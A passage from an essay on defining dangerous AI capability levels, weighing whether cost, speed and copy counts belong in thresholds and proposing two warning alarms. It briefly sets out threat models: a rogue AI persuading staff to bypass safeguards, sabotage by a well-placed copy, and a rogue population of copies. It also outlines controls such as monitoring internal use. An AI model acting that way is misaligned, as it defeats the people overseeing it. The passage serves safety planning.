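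Another option is to state the limit in chip-hours or FLOP instead of dollars, which removes profit margins, subsidies and wages from the definition. The definition would still drift, because better software gets more work out of each chip. Li found that the capacity to run agents has grown faster than 8-bit computing power, so a fixed number of H100-equivalents doesn't mean a fixed number of agents. A limit of 300 chip-hours also doesn't reflect who can afford them. If rents halve, more attackers can pay for the job, but the level stays the same.

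A developer can also build in a safety margin by testing at a higher spending limit than the one it considers dangerous. The margin has to cover the fall in price until the next test, plus the time needed to prepare safeguards:

margin = (yearly fall in price)^(years between tests + years to prepare)

If a developer tests every six months and needs a year to prepare, prices can fall for 18 months between one test and the point when safeguards for the next level are ready. A 13-fold yearly fall therefore requires a margin of 13^1.5, or about 47. If a capability becomes dangerous when it costs $1,000 to use, the developer should test at about $47,000. That figure rises to about $650,000 if prices fall 75-fold a year, and drops to about $3,700 if they fall 2.4-fold. Someone has to choose among these figures, and too high a margin means paying for safeguards years before they are needed.

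Regular retesting reduces the dependence on forecasts. It can be cheap, because an evaluator who recorded the tokens and chip-hours used in each attempt can apply today's prices to last year's results without running the model again. A better harness would require new runs, because it changes the amount of computing the job needs. A fixed schedule can also be too slow. If evaluators had tested Luna at its launch and planned to retest it six months later, they would have missed the price cut for more than five months. A large price change or the opening of a large data centre should trigger a new calculation, even if no retest is due.

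Retesting is of little use once a model's weights are public, because the developer can no longer restrict access if the result changes. The margin for an open model would have to cover all the years in which people might run it. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a margin covering three years is a factor of about 2,200.

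## One combined level or separate measures

A level needs dated prices, safety margins and frequent recalculation only if cost is part of it. The alternative is to define the level by what one copy can do, and to publish cost, speed and the number of copies separately. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Ability is a property of the model, and an evaluator can test it before release.
2. How many copies run, and how fast, depends on the owner.
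3. A level that mixes the two hides which one has changed.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known scale of this kind. It grades progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks, on two dimensions, how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The scale does not take price, speed or the number of copies into account.

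One of the paper's six principles is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Morris and colleagues prefer to ask whether a system *could* replace a certain share of workers, rather than whether it has. If AGI required actual replacement, a system could not qualify until it was deployed, which laws or public opposition might prevent. Focusing on potential also lets evaluators test dangerous skills in a sealed environment.

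Autonomy has its own scale, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (a fully independent agent), because the owner of a very capable system may choose to give it little independence. Morris and colleagues treat ability as a prerequisite for risk, and say that the interface, the task and the user also affect the risk. A count of affordable copies would fit easily as another separate scale.

But the principle excludes only deployment, so a definition can still take cost into account. A system that costs $10,000 an hour arguably has no potential to replace a bookkeeper who earns $30 an hour. A definition based on a fleet of copies also concerns potential, so the principle allows it too.

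The paper's treatment of DALL-E 2, an image generator, gives a reason to include cost. Morris and colleagues rate it "Expert" in theory but perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most people find it hard to write prompts that get the best out of it. They want tests to approximate what users actually get, and what users can afford seems relevant for the same reason.

### Cost and speed on other scales

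Other scales include speed more often than cost. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) makes speed one of ten equally weighted domains. The speed domain covers simple tasks such as reading, copying text and reacting to a signal, so it wouldn't show how long a system would take to do a month's research. A system with full marks in everything else and none for speed would still score 90%. The paper leaves economic measurement to other work. It mentions cost only when defining a different concept, "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks "more effectively and affordably" than people.

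Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, do not include speed among their ten mental faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still want evaluators to measure it for every faculty, since a system that fixes a bug in a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines progress as a rise in one agent's expected performance across a very broad set of tasks, and does not subtract the cost of running the agent.

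The OECD has nine AI capability scales with five levels each. AI is often faster than people at tasks on the lowest levels, so speed alone doesn't raise a system's level. The level descriptions for language, social skills and memory mention adapting in real time. The OECD also notes that AI at level 3 for memory needs "extensive resources", but it doesn't give an amount. The scales show what AI could technically do, and the OECD leaves economic barriers to later analysis. The OECD (2026) compared the levels with the requirements of different occupations and noted that the actual effects would depend on adoption, regulation and how organisations change. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* also lists cost.

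Most of these scales were designed to compare AI with human abilities, so they are only weak evidence that danger levels should leave out cost. Karnofsky starts from possible disasters and includes cost or quantity in several of his tripwires. His persuasion tripwire is a dramatic increase in the number of people persuaded per dollar. One of his cyber tripwires is a dramatic increase in the rate at which people discover serious software flaws. His AI research tripwire is a system that can do the work of a top company's main research teams for a similar total cost.

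### Whether the premises hold

The first premise needs amending because a model's measured ability depends on its spending limit and harness. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, since developers often don't disclose how the parts work and outsiders may be unable to separate them. They accept the awkward consequence that a better harness makes the same model count as more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Someone who favours single-copy levels can reply that the test report should name the harness and the number of tokens allowed. Other evaluators could then repeat the test, and a price cut wouldn't change the result. This reply is good, but it gives up the idea of measuring ability regardless of cost.

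The second premise is partly right. The owner decides how many chips to use and what to run on them, but the computing a model needs for a task depends mostly on the model and its software. An evaluator can measure that computing before release, along with the success rate. The premise is therefore a reason to leave the number of copies out of a level, but not a reason to leave out the computing needed per task.

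The third premise is the most convincing. If a system moves from level 3 to level 4 because it has learned new skills, the developer should test it for new dangers. If it has only become cheaper, the old tests still apply and the developer needs to work out who can now afford it. Developers could publish the components alongside a combined level, as its supporters might point out, but people tend to repeat the headline and drop the details. For example, a summary of the AI researcher survey left out the words "more cheaply".

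### What a level without cost misses

If a capability level ignores cost, a model can reach it in a demonstration that nobody can afford to repeat. Ignoring cost can also place a cheap model at a lower level than an expensive one that would do less harm.

Suppose a criminal group has $100,000 to spend on fraud. A strong model deceives 5% of the people it contacts and costs $50 per conversation. A weak model deceives 1% and costs 10 cents per conversation.

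| | Conversations | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 2,000 | 100 |
| Weak model | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

A single-copy scale would rank the strong model higher, although the weak one has 100 times as many victims. Lowering the level to a 1% success rate would include the weak model, but also models too expensive to be useful to the criminals. A measure of victims per dollar, similar to Karnofsky's persuasion tripwire, would identify the weak model without including the expensive ones.

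The best reply is that society can often adapt to harm that comes from many small incidents. Karnofsky gives this as a reason to leave some threats off his list. Early cases of AI fraud might lead banks to spend more on detecting it, perhaps with the same kind of AI, before the losses became very large. That is plausible for fraud, because victims complain and banks lose money. It is less plausible for an attack on thousands of companies in one night, because defenders would have little time to learn from the first cases.

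A supporter of single-copy levels can say that the unaffordable demonstration should count, because it shows what will be possible when prices fall. That is a good reason to record it, but whether it should trigger the same duties as a cheap system is a separate question.

### Four designs and three systems

Suppose evaluators give three invented systems, Elm, Fir and Hazel, the same 200 tasks. Each attempt takes a week and uses the whole spending limit.

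| Spending limit per task | Elm | Fir | Hazel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| $100 | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| $1,000 | 5% | 60% | 30% |
| $10,000 | 80% | 60% | 30% |

Elm is very capable but expensive, Hazel is mediocre but very cheap, and Fir is in between. There are at least four ways to report these results.

One possible combined score is the number of tasks a company could complete in a week for $1 million, using whichever limit works best. Elm scores 80, Fir 2,000 and Hazel 30,000. Hazel's score is 375 times Elm's, even though at least half of the tasks are ones that Elm can complete and Hazel can't. A formula that gave more weight to ability could reverse the order, and the test results don't show which weights are right. Hendrycks and colleagues have a similar worry about their own total score. A system with no long-term memory could score 90% and still be severely impaired,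 so they recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains.

One option is to define the level for a single copy with a stated budget. If the level requires a system to complete half of the tasks at $1,000 each, only Fir reaches it. At $10,000 each, both Elm and Fir do. The test is clear, but a threat modeller has to choose the right budget in advance, and Hazel fails at every budget.

One design reports the ability level and the number of affordable copies separately, so nobody has to decide how many copies of a weaker model are worth one copy of a stronger model. Suppose level 1 means completing 25% of the tasks, level 2 50% and level 3 75%. With $1 million a week, a company could run 100 copies of Elm at level 3, 1,000 copies of Fir at level 2 or 100,000 copies of Hazel at level 1.

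The table above is a rough version of *a full curve*. Anyone who has the curve can calculate the other three, but it doesn't show when a developer has to act. It also gets expensive to measure at the high end, since testing one system on all 200 tasks costs $2,000 at the lowest limit and $2 million at the highest.

The designs differ in how stable they are when the price of computing falls tenfold. All three combined scores rise tenfold, although the systems themselves have not changed. Elm now reaches the single-copy level at $1,000, unless the evaluators stated the budget in tokens. In the pair, the numbers of copies rise tenfold, but the ability levels stay the same if the evaluators hold the computing per task fixed. In the curve, every result moves up one row.

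| Design | Clarity | Stability | Testability | Fit to threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | Simple to quote, hard to interpret | Poor | Easy once someone has chosen a formula | Poor where a few brilliant successes are enough |
| Single-copy level with a budget | Good | Good if the budget is in tokens | Good | Good for single attacks, poor for harm in bulk |
| Pair | Good, with two numbers to remember | Good for ability, poor for the number of copies | One test and one calculation | Good for both |
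| Full curve | Hard for non-experts | Moves with prices but keeps its shape | Expensive at the high end | Very good, once someone adds thresholds |

The pair seems the best of the four for a published level, supported by as much of the curve as evaluators have the budget to measure. Its main weakness is that the number of copies depends on who is paying. A criminal group with $10,000 a week could run one copy of Elm, 10 of Fir or 1,000 of Hazel. A developer would have to publish a count for each type of actor, and none of the counts would show how well the copies work together.

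### One brilliant copy

A system could be better than any human scientist but need all the AI chips in a large country to run a single copy. If those chips amounted to five million H100-equivalents, about a third of the world's total in January 2026, the copy would cost $10 million an hour to run at $2 per chip-hour, or $240 million a day.

The combined score would be close to zero, far below Hazel's. If the level were measured with a single copy, the system would fail with a $10,000 budget and reach the top level with no budget limit. The pair would be the top ability level and one copy, which is accurate but doesn't show how worried people should be.

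The success is at least a warning, provided it wasn't a fluke. Checking that with ten repeats of a day-long test would cost $2.4 billion. If the running cost fell 13-fold a year, Epoch AI's average rate, a day of running the system would cost about $1.4 million after two years. The cost could fall faster, because the owner might ask the system how to make itself cheaper or train a smaller model on its answers.

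The system may also be a present danger, depending on the threat and the owner. A government at war might pay $240 million for a new weapon design or a way into an enemy's networks. Although the copy is expensive, a design or program it produces costs almost nothing to reproduce. The system could also endanger the people running it. Karnofsky raises the possibility that a rogue AI with extreme powers of persuasion could get a company's employees to help it bypass the safeguards, which would take only one copy.

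Threats that require many copies are much less of a concern with a system that uses a country's entire supply of AI chips. The system couldn't become a rogue population, because it would have nowhere else to run, and it couldn't hide while using that many chips. Its owner would probably find it easier to shut down than a million small copies spread around the world.

So the brilliant copy is a warning for everyone. It is already a danger if a government controls it and a few answers are enough to cause great harm. It would be neither a warning nor a danger if each answer took 50 years and there were no prospect of making it faster.

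### Two alarms

A threat modeller can use two warning thresholds to cover both a single highly capable copy and many cheap copies. AI crosses the first when it can do a dangerous task at any price, and the second when enough AI labour to do harm in bulk becomes affordable.

"Any price" still needs a spending limit, and a sensible one is the most that the richest plausible attacker would spend on the task. Evaluators often can't spend that much, so they would have to extrapolate from cheaper runs or use what Karnofsky calls *limit evals*, the hardest tests of a dangerous ability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Passing wouldn't prove that the model has the dangerous ability, but Karnofsky thinks developers should then assume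 a strong possibility that it does.

The "possible at any price" alarm should start the preparations that take longest. The developer would strengthen security around the weights and control who can spend very large amounts on a single task. It would also start tracking how much computing the task needs and warn those who would have to defend against the threat. If one or a few successes could cause a catastrophe, as with a biological weapon or sabotage by a well-placed copy, this alarm should trigger the full safeguards immediately, because an alarm based on numbers would come too late.

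The "affordable in numbers" alarm should trigger limits on quantity. These might include a cap on how many copies work on one project, monitoring of the developer's internal use, a limit on how many copies a customer can run at once, and an outside review before the developer assigns more chips to the work.

This second alarm needs its own, lower standard of ability. Suppose the first goes off when a system completes 75% of the tasks at $10,000 each, and the second when a system can complete 10,000 tasks a week for $1 million. Elm sets off the first alarm, Hazel the second, and Fir neither. If the second alarm also required a 75% success rate, Hazel would never set it off, however cheap Hazel became.

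One objection is that the "possible at any price" alarm could go off years before most attackers could afford the task, and developers might learn to ignore it. That risk is greater if the alarm stops them from selling a useful product than if it mostly starts work they will need to do anyway, though even then strong security is expensive.

The opposite problem is that the first capable system might already be cheap to run, as Jurkovic suggested, leaving no gap. Both alarms would then go off in the same round of tests, and the model might have to be held back until the developer's slowest preparations were finished.
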